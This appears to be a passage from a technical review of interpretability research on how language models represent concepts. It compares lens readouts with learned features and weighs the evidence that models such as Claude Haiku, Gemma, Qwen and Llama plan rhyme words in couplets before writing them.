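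Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". The team also found that four tokens of this kind appeared in readouts for ambiguous text such as puns, crossword clues and gibberish, a result Gurnee and colleagues had not reported. When the researchers steered against these tokens, Qwen was less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme.

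Nanda describes this finding as preliminary. The team hand-picked the prompts for their strong readouts and used only two for each type of text. Ablating the tokens instead of steering against them had little effect. The finding still illustrates how much the readout depends on the model's vocabulary.

For smaller models, the readouts have more support than the claims about what the model uses. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies both lenses to Gemma-3-4b with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" from layer 21 of 34 and ranked it first in layers 22 to 24. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This test repeats the readout from the spider experiment on a single prompt but doesn't check whether the model uses the concept.

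The main prompt in *JLence*, the unreviewed reimplementation for Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models, asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In Gemma-2-9b, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" first at layer 25, six layers before the logit lens did, with "France" close behind. "France" also ranked first at layer 6 of the smallest Qwen model. Only the "France" rankings are evidence of finding the intermediate concept, because "Paris" is the answer.

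*JLence* reports different results from those for Claude on how often each lens's top token matches the model's own prediction. In Qwen2.5-7B at layer 19, the Jacobian lens matched at 10.7 per cent of positions and the logit lens at 2.7 per cent. The Jacobian lens also led in the middle layers of Gemma-2-9b, but by less. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the logit lens did as well or better. The Jacobian lens's poor next-token accuracy in Sonnet may therefore not be a general property of the method.

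*JLence* also repeated the swap from France to China. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, a single swap changed the answers for the capital to Beijing, the language to Mandarin, the continent to Asia and the currency to the renminbi. As a control, *JLence* applied the same swap to a question about Germany, whose answer should have stayed "Berlin". It did in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but not in the 1.5-billion-parameter one or in Gemma, where "Beijing" reached a probability of 0.72. In those two models, the swap seems to have replaced something shared by European countries rather than France in particular.

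The results on unused words did not replicate at any size tested. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the named language, as in Sonnet, but it also made the models continue the passage in French. Ablation was no more selective. In the Gemma model, removing 40 directions that summarise the J-space lowered scores on multi-step reasoning by 35.6 per cent, while removing 40 random directions lowered them by 31.8 per cent. On routine tasks, removing the random directions lowered scores more, by 42.9 per cent compared with 17.4 per cent for the J-space directions.

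*JLence* attributes these failures to model size, arguing that small models use the same directions for everything. The experiments can't isolate the effect of size, because the ablation in Gemma removed one fixed set of directions for all inputs, whereas Gurnee and colleagues chose the ten most active vectors at each position. A second ablation, in the Qwen models, chose vectors for each input but also failed to impair reasoning selectively. A fair test of the size explanation would run the same procedure on small and large models from one family.

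## Features that stand for a rhyme word still to come

A lens assigns one direction to every token in the vocabulary, whether or not the model has a matching direction. An auxiliary network, by contrast, learns features from the model's internal vectors without using the vocabulary, and researchers then work out what each feature stands for. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found features for rhyme words that were active before the model started writing the line, and edited them to see how the line would change.

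### Projecting a learned feature

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that approximates a residual-stream vector h as a sum of a few learned directions. Leaving out a constant offset,

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is the output direction of one feature, and each a is that feature's activation, which is zero for almost all features on any given text. Training adjusts the directions so that the sum stays close to h while few features are active.

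Researchers usually label a feature by reading the passages where it is most active. They can also use vocabulary projection, which multiplies the feature's vector d by the unembedding matrix. The result, W_U d, gives every token a score, and the feature promotes the tokens with the highest scores. Neuronpedia, a site for exploring features, describes an automatic labelling method on its blog, *The Residual Stream*. The method also uses these top tokens, and is better at identifying features that make the model say a particular word next.

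In the toy vocabulary of "coming", "fight" and "night", a feature with direction d = (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.9 on "fight", 0.35 on "night" and 0.1 on "coming". With an activation of 2, it adds 1.8 to the logit of "fight". This is its direct effect, meaning its contribution to the output if no later layer responds to it.

Later layers usually respond to what a feature adds to the stream. Suppose the stream has a third number that no token's row uses, and a feature has the direction (0, 0, 1). The projection gives this feature a score of zero for every token, even though a later feed-forward block might react to the third number by adding (0, 2, 0) to the stream, which raises the logit of "fight" by 2.

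The projection W_U d also misses effects on later positions. The final vector at a line break determines only the first token of the next line, so the direct effect of a "rabbit" feature there would be to make the line start with "rabbit". The feature can influence the end of the line only through attention, which W_U d leaves out. The planning test by Nainani and colleagues first selects features whose projection ranks a future token near the top, so it would miss a planning feature that works only through attention.

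### The carrot couplet

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, writes rhymes. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. A transcoder takes the input of a feed-forward block and predicts its output, and in the cross-layer version, as Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains, it also predicts the outputs of all later blocks. Each feature therefore has a separate output direction for every layer it writes to. Its direct effect on the logits, ignoring normalisation, comes from adding these directions together before projecting them:

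W_U (d_l + d_(l+1) + … + d_L)

where l is the feature's own layer and L is the last.

*Circuit Tracing*, the companion methods paper, describes how to replace the feed-forward blocks with the transcoder and draw an attribution graph. The graph's nodes are the features active on one prompt, and its links show how much each feature contributes to others and to the output. Because the graph describes a substitute for the model, Lindsey and colleagues use it as a source of hypotheses, which they test by editing features in Haiku itself.

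Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Haiku could have written this without planning. After "starving", both the rhyme with "grab it" and the idea of a hungry animal favour "rabbit", so the model could have combined the two only when it reached that word. Lindsey and colleagues initially expected it to improvise like this. A good rhyme therefore isn't evidence of planning. *What's the plan?* (2026), which calls Lindsey and colleagues' work the first study of implicit planning in poetry generation, points out that much simpler programs had already written rhymed verse with some success.

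When Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph back from "rabbit", they found that important features were active at the line break, before the second line began. The graph suggested this sequence:

1. Features active at "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for rhymes with "it" and similar sounds.
2. The rhyme features activate features for candidate words, including "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break.
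3. At the end of the second line, the candidate features contribute to "say rabbit" features, which promote the token itself.

Vocabulary projection suits the "say rabbit" features, whose role is to produce the next token. It may be less informative about the candidate features. Lindsey and colleagues found an equivalent feature for "green" in another poem. That feature is active on the word "green" in many contexts, even when it is misspelled. In ordinary text, a feature like this marks a word that is already there, so there is no obvious reason for it to promote the same word again. The passages where it is active identify it more reliably than its projection would.

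### Editing the plan at the line break

To test the sequence, the researchers suppressed some features and injected others at the line break. They suppressed a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value, which is a stronger edit than removing it. Editing the features for candidate words or those for rhyme sounds strongly affected the probability of the final word.

They then repeated one edit at each token position, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green". The edit changed the final word only at the line break. If the "green" feature made Haiku more likely to output "green" from then on, injecting it later in the line should have worked too. The result is consistent with a model looking up the planned word at a particular position. That position may differ between models, since Ma and Rui replaced the whole vector at the line break in two open models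 without changing the rhyme.

To see whether the plan also shaped the rest of the line, Lindsey and colleagues drew another graph for the word "like". The same "rabbit" features were active at the line break and promoted features associated with comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku changed this part of the line to wording that led up to "habit".

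Haiku also rewrote the whole second line after each edit, and 500 samples per experiment were used to estimate how often each final word occurred. Haiku changed the structure of the line to suit the new ending.

To test this beyond the carrot couplet, the researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended the line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases (35 of 50, if they tried each word once in every poem). In a poem about moonlight, the original second line ended in "night". With "green" injected, Haiku set the scene in a meadow, and with "rabbit" it described a white rabbit on a path. The new word fitted less well in some lines, including one about a bot that "tried to be helpful and green".

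One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare". Either the researchers counted close synonyms as successes, or they included this line by mistake. If the feature did produce "hare", it may represent the animal more than the exact word. That matters when interpreting the feature as a planned rhyme, because "rabbit" and "hare" rhyme with different words.

The injected words mostly didn't rhyme with the first line, so Haiku usually broke the rhyme when it ended the next line with them. This is good evidence that a word represented at the line break can influence how Haiku writes the next line. It doesn't show how often Haiku represents such a word without intervention, because the model might use an injected word even in a poem where it wouldn't have represented a rhyme word in advance.

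Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may have failed to learn features for some planned words, or that Haiku may not always plan. Their results can't distinguish between these explanations, so "half" is not an estimate of how often Haiku plans.

The choice of examples adds to the uncertainty. The researchers say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. They present these cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, without claiming that they are typical.

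The graph may also misdescribe the steps in between. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, a post on LessWrong, trained cross-layer transcoders on a toy model whose computation was known. A transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same output, and common penalties for using too many features encouraged this. The post offers only preliminary evidence of the same problem in real language models. For the couplet, the route from rhyme sound to candidate word to final word may therefore be simpler in the graph than in Haiku. The method also takes Haiku's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why later positions attend to the line break.

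Neither problem undermines the main result, because the researchers made the edits in Haiku and measured the words it wrote. An edit can show that the features influence the line even if the graph gets some steps wrong.

### From "coming" to "morning"

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a similar experiment on Sonnet 4.5, using lens vectors instead of trained features. The first line was "The soldier marched into the night," and the Jacobian lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. The model completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight."

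Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the lens vectors for "fight" and "light" at every token position. The word after "Prepared to face the" changed from "coming" to "morning", and the line ended in "morning light". "Fight" and "light" both rhyme with "night", so the swap changed the planned word but kept the rhyme.

The result would have been much weaker if only the last word had changed. The lens vector for "light" by construction tends to make the model output "light" now or later. Adding it and getting "light" shows that the edit works, but not that the word influenced the rest of the line. The model might store a rhyme word at the line break and not use it until the end.

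"Morning" is more informative because it is neither of the swapped words and doesn't rhyme with "night". The model wrote it before reaching the rhyme, so the edited representation must already have been affecting earlier words. Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning requires this as well as an effect on the target word. The change from "fight" to "light" adds little, since "light" is a natural word to write after "morning" even without a plan.

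A simpler explanation still needs to be ruled out. "Morning" and "light" often occur together, so their lens vectors may overlap. Adding the vector for "light" would then also raise the score of "morning" directly, and the model might have produced "morning" for that reason rather than in preparation for "light".

The swap covered every position, including the one just before "coming", where such a push could act immediately. Editing only the line break, as Lindsey and colleagues did, makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because some attention heads copy lens vectors to later positions almost unchanged. Measuring the overlap directly, as Hanna and Ameisen did for "accountant" and "an", would be a better check. The change around "like" in the carrot couplet is less open to this objection, since "like" is much less related in meaning to "rabbit" than "morning" is to "light".

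| | Carrot couplet | Soldier couplet |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Directions edited | Transcoder features | Lens vectors |
| Position of the edit | Line break | Every position |
| Planned word | "rabbit" | "fight" |
| Earlier wording affected | The comparison beginning with "like" | "coming" became "morning" |
| Wider test on poems | Injections in 25 poems | None reported with this example |

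The soldier couplet is a single example. Gurnee and colleagues measured the success rate of swaps only on factual questions, and they used their set of couplets to compare how well lenses decode, so neither result shows how often a swap like this one works.

Both models are closed, so independent researchers who want to test other poems have to use open models. The two experiments support each other to some extent, because they used different models and different methods for finding directions. But they share several authors, including Gurnee and Lindsey, and the researchers chose the examples in both.

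### How features relate to lens vectors

Feature directions can also be compared directly with lens vectors. Gradient pursuit can decompose a feature's direction d into lens vectors, just as it decomposes h. The result describes the feature as a short list of weighted words plus a remainder.

For example, suppose that the lens vectors for "rabbit" and "hare" are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and that a feature has the direction (0.55, 0.2, 0.81). This direction equals 0.4 times "rabbit" plus 0.25 times "hare", plus a remainder of (0, 0, 0.81). The two words account for about 34 per cent of its squared length, so someone who looked only at them would have a sensible label for the feature but would miss most of its direction.

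The words from this decomposition can differ from those in W_U d, because a lens vector includes average effects through later layers and on later positions. The decomposition is therefore better suited to features that act indirectly, but averaging can still hide effects that vary with context.

Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small fraction of sparse autoencoder features have directions that align with the J-space. The rest were mostly low-level features for syntax and bookkeeping. The lens therefore leaves out most features, though many of those have little to do with the concepts researchers usually look for.

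The aligned features also seem to have more influence on later processing. The researchers sorted features by the excess kurtosis of their lens scores, which is high when a few tokens stand out. They passed each direction through the next feed-forward block and compared the length of the output with the typical length for random directions. In the middle layers, lens vectors gave outputs up to about 10 times as long as those from random directions. The 1 per cent of features with the highest kurtosis had the largest outputs of any features, while the bottom half had outputs about as long as those from random directions.

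In the early part of the middle band, these top features were amplified even more than the lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the features may be closer to the directions the model uses, because each lens vector has to correspond to a single token. The measurement is approximate because it tests each direction on its own, whereas a feed-forward block normally receives many directions at once and its response to one can depend on the others.

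How closely features align with words also depends on how they were trained. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, note that an ordinary feature can help to reconstruct a vector while lying far from any token's input embedding. They added a term to the training objective that pulls each feature towards its nearest embedding:

loss = reconstruction error − λ × average over features of max_v cos(d, w_v)

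Here w_v is the input embedding of token v, and λ sets the strength of the pull. Each feature is named after the nearest token. In GPT-2 small, between 89 and 94 per cent of features in layers 0 to 10 had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a token's embedding. The network still reconstructed the model's vectors about as well as a standard sparse autoencoder. Forcing the features to equal the embeddings exactly gave worse reconstructions.

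This alignment comes from the training objective, so it isn't evidence that GPT-2 itself stores information along word directions. It does show that two sets of features can describe the same vectors about equally well yet differ greatly in how closely they match words. The small fraction that Gurnee and colleagues found therefore depends partly on the autoencoder they used. Also, one measure compares features with input embeddings and the other with lens vectors. An input embedding represents a token the model has read, and in the examples that Zhang, Yu and colleagues examined, many of the names matched nearby input words. Such a name wouldn't identify a feature as a plan for a later word.

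Neither rhyme experiment shows whether the "rabbit" features at Haiku's line break align with lens vectors, and the alignment study used a different model and kind of feature. If they do align, the Jacobian lens could help explain the poems in which Lindsey and colleagues found no features for planned words. Researchers could use the lens at the line break in those poems to check whether the eventual rhyme ranked higher than other words that rhymed and fitted the topic. If it did, and swapping it changed the wording of the line, the transcoder probably missed the plan. If the rhyme didn't rank higher, the question would remain open, because the lens can also miss planned words.

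## Whether open models plan their rhymes

The carrot couplet is evidence that, before Claude 3.5 Haiku starts the second line, a representation at the line break already influences which word will end it. Five studies from 2026 looked for the same mechanism in open models and reached different conclusions. One describes implicit planning as universal from 1 billion parameters upwards, while another found no sign of a rhyme plan at the line break in models of up to 2.6 billion parameters.

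A model might instead improvise, starting the line without a planned ending and choosing a rhyme only when it needs one. Both methods can produce a good couplet, so the studies edited the models' internal vectors to tell them apart. If the plan is stored at the line break, changing the vector there should change the rhyme, and the words leading up to it should change to fit. An improvising model doesn't need the vector at the line break, because it can use the first line's last word when it reaches the rhyme.

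The position of the edit therefore matters. Any model must use the last word of the first line to rhyme with it, so editing the vector there may amount to giving the model a different first line. That would change the rhyme whether the model plans or improvises. A line break has no sound of its own, so any information about the rhyme at that position must have come from earlier tokens.

### Steering towards a rhyme sound

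The January 2026 study *What’s the plan?* covers 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. The researchers collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme sounds, using 85 to build steering vectors and 20 to test them. To steer from "-ing" to "-ight", for example, they computed

v = average h over "-ight" lines − average h over "-ing" lines

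with h taken from the same layer and position in every line. The lines cover many topics, so most of what remains after the subtraction should concern the sound. They added 1.5 v at a single position and let the model write the second line.

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. In most of them, the new sound appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. The researchers chose the best layer and position for each model, which may make these rates slightly too high. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. It did not work in Llama 3.1 8B, which is almost as large as Gemma 2 9B.

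A sparse autoencoder feature shows the same difference between the two models. In Gemma 2 9B, feature 5862 is active on words that rhyme with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets with that rhyme, it was usually also active at the line break after the first line, when the rhyme was still to come, but not at the one after the second. Both lines end in the same sound, so if the feature's activity at a line break only reflected the preceding word, it should have been active at both. The closest equivalent feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on the same words but not at line breaks.

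Feature 5862 also affects the output. Subtracting a feature for words that rhyme with "deep" and adding feature 5862 at the line break produced an "-ight" ending in 832 of 1,000 completions.

To test whether the earlier words in a line set up its rhyme, the researchers deleted the couplet's first line and the second line's final word, then asked the model to fill in the gap. One couplet begins "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick". Gemma 2 9B continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick", but steering it towards "-ain" changed the words after "enduring" to "sun and rain". If the model still completes "enduring sun and" with "rain" when the first line is missing, the wording must favour that ending. In all 23 models, unsteered lines led to the right sound more often than chance, and steered lines led to the new sound at similar rates.

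This is evidence that the rhyme influences earlier words, but not that the influence begins at the line break. "Sun and" comes just before the rhyme, and a model could choose those words after improvising most of the line.

In Gemma 2 9B, the researchers traced much of the effect to two attention heads. Throughout the second line, both heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break, but they mostly affect the output near the end of the second line. In four couplets, giving only these two heads their values from the steered run reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect on the next token's logits.

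The models also seem to plan a sound more than a particular word. When the researchers steered between "night" and "light", which rhyme, they could change the probability of a given word by at most 20 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 per cent in Gemma 3 27B. In Haiku, by contrast, Lindsey and colleagues edited features for particular words such as "rabbit".

### Decodable in many models, used in one

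In May 2026, Ma and Rui studied the same question using probes and activation patching. Their probes at the line break easily beat the baseline from ordinary text. Ma and Rui also compared these probes with ones at the first token of the second line. If the rhyme were only part of a general summary of the context, probes should do about equally well at both positions.

The advantage of the line break grew with model size. In the Gemma 3 family, it rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, the advantage was indistinguishable from zero in models with up to 8 billion parameters but clear in the largest models, which have 32 billion and 70 billion respectively.

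For the patching test, they used pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They replaced the vector at one position in the first run with the corresponding vector from the second and checked whether the new line rhymed with "fear". The table shows the percentage of cases in which this happened when they replaced the vector at every layer.

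| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 78 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75 | 2 |

Of the 14 models patched, the line break had a substantial effect only in Gemma 3 27B, at 67 per cent. No other model exceeded 7 per cent. Each figure comes from 100 completions but only five pairs of lines, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The gap is too large to be explained by that uncertainty, and steering vectors gave the same result in the three largest models.

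The probes and the interventions therefore agree about Gemma 3 27B and disagree about the largest Qwen and Llama models.

Replacing one layer at a time in Gemma 3 27B showed that information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break. In early layers, only the last word had an effect. Around layer 30 of 62, its effect dropped sharply and the line break's effect rose, peaking at 63 per cent at layer 33. By then, later positions were getting the rhyme mainly from the line break.

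Attention heads move the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Ma and Rui ranked the heads by how strongly the line break attended to the rhyme word, then patched the top few together. Patching the first three had almost no effect, but patching the first five produced the new rhyme in 46 per cent of lines. In a stricter version, which let through only the information these heads had read from the last word, the figure was 57 per cent. Patching random sets of heads or the feed-forward blocks had no effect.

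### Articles before couplets

Hanna and Ameisen first looked for planning over shorter distances. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters for both forward planning (causing a later word) and backward planning (making the words before it fit). In their simplest tasks, only one earlier token has to fit the later word.

Whether a model chose correctly between "a" and "an" before a noun depended strongly on the model's size. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models sometimes wrote "an" where it was needed, and the 14-billion-parameter model did so in over 80 per cent of cases. Even models that did poorly had features for the planned noun. Where the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had wrongly written "a", amplifying these features fivefold made "an" much more likely.

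In a second task, models had to choose "is" or "are" before a number, as in "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". Models with 8 billion parameters or more were almost always right. Smaller ones could do the subtraction but wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog", so they didn't use the answer to choose the verb. Results were weaker for Spanish articles, where no model correctly wrote "la" more than 60 per cent of the time and few planning features were active.

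*What's the plan?* describes a related test on Gemma 3 27B that separates planning from a direct effect of steering on the verb. For a question about seven keys of which four were lost, steering towards the answer "1" made the model write "is" in 93 per cent of completions and "1" in 58 per cent. Putting "is" into the prompt without steering never produced "1", so the wrong verb alone did not cause the wrong number. But steering rarely changed the number on other questions, so the result shows only that such planning can occur.

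For couplets, Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines and traced how the models completed them. In the larger models, the process looks mostly like improvisation with a late lookup:

1. Features for rhyme sounds become active at the end of the first line.
2. The model writes most of the second line with little influence from them.
3. As the line nears its end, "near end of line" features become active and direct attention back to the first line.
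4. Attention brings the rhyme sound forward, and the model picks a word that fits.

Edits to the models' features support this account. In all but the smallest model, amplifying the "near end of line" features early in the second line made the rhyme appear more than two words too soon. Suppressing them in the same models reduced rhyming accuracy to below 20 per cent on couplets the models had originally rhymed correctly.

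At the end of the first line, the researchers then suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound and amplified those for a sound from another couplet. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, about 40 per cent of the new lines ended in the new rhyme. Without any edit, the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60 per cent of the time. The larger models therefore meet the condition for forward planning, although the edit was made where the model had just read the rhyme word, not at a separate line break.

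They tested backward planning by removing the last word from both the original and the edited second lines. They gave each shortened line back to the model, still steered towards the new rhyme, and compared how often it found a suitable word. The model did about equally well with either line. The edit had changed the wording, and at 8 and 14 billion parameters the change was larger than random sampling would produce, but the new wording didn't help the model complete the new rhyme.

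This test could miss a modest effect. The model was still being steered towards the new sound, and strong enough steering might produce the rhyme whatever words came before it. Without steering, the model produced the original rhyme about 60 per cent of the time after the edited lines and nearly always after the original lines, a difference in the direction that backward planning predicts. But the experiment included only couplets that the model had rhymed successfully, which guarantees a high score for the original lines.

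Hanna and Ameisen found hints of planning over a few words. A feature that promotes "night" sometimes became active before the model wrote "in the night". When they steered the model with such features in children's stories, it occasionally produced a fitting phrase, such as "had a recurring dream" for "dream". Even with the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10 per cent of the steered texts contained the promoted word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding words to fit it.

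### The line break in small models

Two studies by one researcher come closest to repeating the original edit on Haiku, in which suppressing one planned word and injecting another worked only at the line break. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, April 2026) reported the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using cross-layer transcoders that other researchers had published. One prompt was a four-line poem that stopped at "And found a hidden passage", just before a word to rhyme with "about". Injecting a feature for "around" at the last position raised that word's probability from about 0.00000005 to 0.457, while injecting it at any earlier position had no effect.

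The effect does occur at a single position, but that position is immediately before the rhyme. The edit therefore changes only the next token, which doesn't support the original claim. A July 2026 correction acknowledges this and reports that the line break had no causal effect in these models in later experiments.

The same paper found that six methods that don't use transcoder features, including steering with differences of averages, all failed to redirect the rhyme. It originally concluded that planning has no direction in the residual stream, but its correction limits the claim to those six methods. In *What's the plan?*, steering towards rhyme sounds at the last word of the first line succeeded in models as small as 1 billion parameters, so the failures more likely reflect how and where the six methods were applied.

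*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, September 2026) then tested the line break directly. The study covers four models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and six transcoders. To find features to edit, it compared every feature's output direction with the whole vocabulary, kept the features whose top tokens were ordinary English words, and sorted them by rhyme using a pronouncing dictionary.

The first experiment tested 444 pairs, each combining a prompt with an injected feature, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The injection had a clear effect in 247 pairs, always at the final position. At the line breaks, the probability of the injected word never rose above 3.3 times its typical level across the prompt, which was itself far too low to affect the text.

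Random features also had their greatest effect at the final position, though the effect was much smaller. An edit there acts directly on the next token, while an edit at an earlier position acts on it only through attention. A peak at the final position is therefore not evidence that the model makes its decision there.

These prompts also left the models nothing to plan, since only the rhyme was missing. Jacopin therefore cut the prompts at the last line break, edited the vector there, and let the models write the whole line. This produced 8,640 lines, a quarter with no edit and the rest with suppression, injection or both. With both suppression and injection, the injected word appeared in 1,545 of 2,160 lines and was the first word in 1,540 of those. The number of lines ending in the injected word's rhyme sound rose only from 21 to 44. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found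 out", which opens with the injected word and keeps the original rhyme.

Some of that small increase came from lines that ended by repeating the injected word. Without those lines, the count for the Gemma model that produced most of them rose from 17 to 23 of 720, which could easily be chance. Jacopin also used a stricter count that excluded every line containing the injected word. This count fell from 17 to zero, and Jacopin concludes that the edit removes rhymes the model would otherwise have produced. That doesn't follow, because 703 of the 720 edited lines contained the word, which left only 17 to count.

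The experiment is also a weak test of planning, as Jacopin accepts. The search through output directions favours features that promote a word such as "around", and these features make the model write the word as soon as possible. A planned word would have to stay unwritten until the end of the line.

A count of all active features was meant to catch plans that the search had missed. It compared the share of features that promoted the coming rhyme at line breaks with the share at ordinary positions within lines. For Gemma 2 2B, the shares were 0 per cent at line breaks and 0.28 per cent within lines, and for Llama 3.2 1B, they were 1.02 and 2.06 per cent. In three of the five Qwen3 comparisons, the share was higher at the line break, by at most 0.07 percentage points, although the paper's text says that this never happened. Each comparison used only one prompt, so such differences are weak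 evidence either way. Like the search, the count identifies features by their output, so it can miss the same plans.

The strongest evidence comes from a test that did not use features. Jacopin wrote pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. Jacopin then copied the vector at the following line break, at every layer, from one poem into the other, and had Gemma 2 2B write the fourth line. The model normally rhymed in 28 to 30 per cent of lines, so if the vector at the line break determined the rhyme, around 350 of the 1,260 patched lines should have taken the other poem's rhyme. In the test, 11 did, compared with 4 without the patch.

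The two poems' vectors at the line break differed, so this position held some information about the rhyme word, but Gemma 2 2B didn't use it to choose the rhyme. Ma and Rui found much the same for larger models in other families.

Jacopin thinks the simplest explanation of these results is that the model improvises, choosing the rhyme as it writes it. An earlier version of the paper presented this as a finding. After criticism from reviewers, the current version calls it an inference from the absence of evidence for planning, which is the most the experiments support.

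### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears when the results are sorted by the position of the edit.

| Study | Models | Last word of first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What’s the plan?* | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Changes the rhyme in all | Strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Changes the rhyme in most | Strong effect only in Gemma 3 27B |
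| Hanna and Ameisen | Five Qwen-3 models, 0.6B to 14B | Changes the rhyme at 8B and 14B | Not tested separately |
| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Not the focus | No clear effect |

The two largest surveys used different methods and agree on every family they share. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma 2, so Gemma 2 9B isn't an exception. The claim that planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters is based on edits at the last word, while the negative results concern the line break, so they can both be true.

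Model size explains part of the pattern. The line break starts to matter between 12 and 27 billion parameters in Gemma 3, and between 2 and 9 billion in Gemma 2. Going by that trend, every model in Jacopin's study was too small to show the effect. But size can't explain everything, since Gemma 2 9B uses the line break and the much larger Llama 3 70B doesn't.

Something about the Gemma models may make this route more likely. One possible cause is the vocabulary, since Gemma has separate tokens for a comma and a line break, whereas Qwen and Llama combine the two. But the vocabulary can't be sufficient, because Gemma 3 12B has the same one as the 27-billion-parameter model and shows no effect. Ma and Rui leave open whether the cause is the architecture or the training.

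The definition of planning matters most for the Qwen models, where *What’s the plan?* reports backward planning and Hanna and Ameisen find little. *What’s the plan?* checks whether the wording of a line leads to the right sound more often than chance, a fairly weak test that a model can pass by adjusting the last two or three words. Hanna and Ameisen check whether replacing the rhyme makes the rest of the line fit the new one better. A model that looks up the sound near the end of the line and then prepares a short phrase for it would pass the first test and might fail the second.

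Such a model settles the line's ending after the line begins but before it reaches the final word. The Qwen lookup and the late-acting heads in Gemma 2 9B both fit this description. Whether this counts as planning depends on how far ahead one expects a plan to reach.

The remaining explanation is that the methods miss plans spread over many features. This is a serious objection to searches based on output directions. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half the poems they examined. The objection is weaker against patching, which replaces the whole vector regardless of how the model encodes the plan. Patching the line break failed in Gemma 2 2B and in 13 of Ma and Rui's 14 models.

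But patching can also miss information that a model uses. Both studies patched the line break but left the last word of the first line unchanged, so later positions could still read the original rhyme from that word. A model that draws on both positions might follow the last word when they conflict. Gemma 3 27B does keep the information in more than one place. In *What's the plan?*, it could still rhyme when the researchers blocked attention to either the last word or the line break, but not when they blocked both. Patching the line break alone changed most of its rhymes. In the other models, a failed patch shows that the line break can't override the last word, but the model might still use it.

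One could test this by letting the line break read the rhyme word as usual but blocking all later positions from reading it. If Llama 3 70B or Qwen3 32B still rhymed, that would mean its line break holds a usable copy of the rhyme that the model normally doesn't need.

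## Reading words and phrases of several tokens

The Jacobian lens can read out only single tokens, so *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced two extensions, the template lens and the oracle lens, that give a whole phrase its own direction. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) proposed a third, Concept Lens, and compared it with the other two.

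### What a single token leaves out

If a vocabulary splits "blackmail" into "black" and "mail", the readout from a model that recognises a blackmail attempt can show only those fragments. A researcher who sees "black" near the top of the list may take it for a colour. Phrases cause the same confusion. Gong and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a sentence asking for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and to find it the model should first identify a black hole. At layer 24, the Jacobian lens ranked "black" eighth, but a researcher can't tell from that token alone whether it stands for "black hole" or another phrase beginning with "black".

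An obvious way to read a phrase is to average the lens vectors of its tokens. In a toy case, the vectors for "black", "hole" and "coffee" are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the averages are (0.5, 0.5, 0) for "black hole" and (0.5, 0, 0.5) for "black coffee". A stream of (2, 0, 0), which might come from a sentence about black paint, scores 1 on both phrases, although the sentence concerns neither. Averaging also loses word order, so "guest house" and "house guest" would have the same vector.

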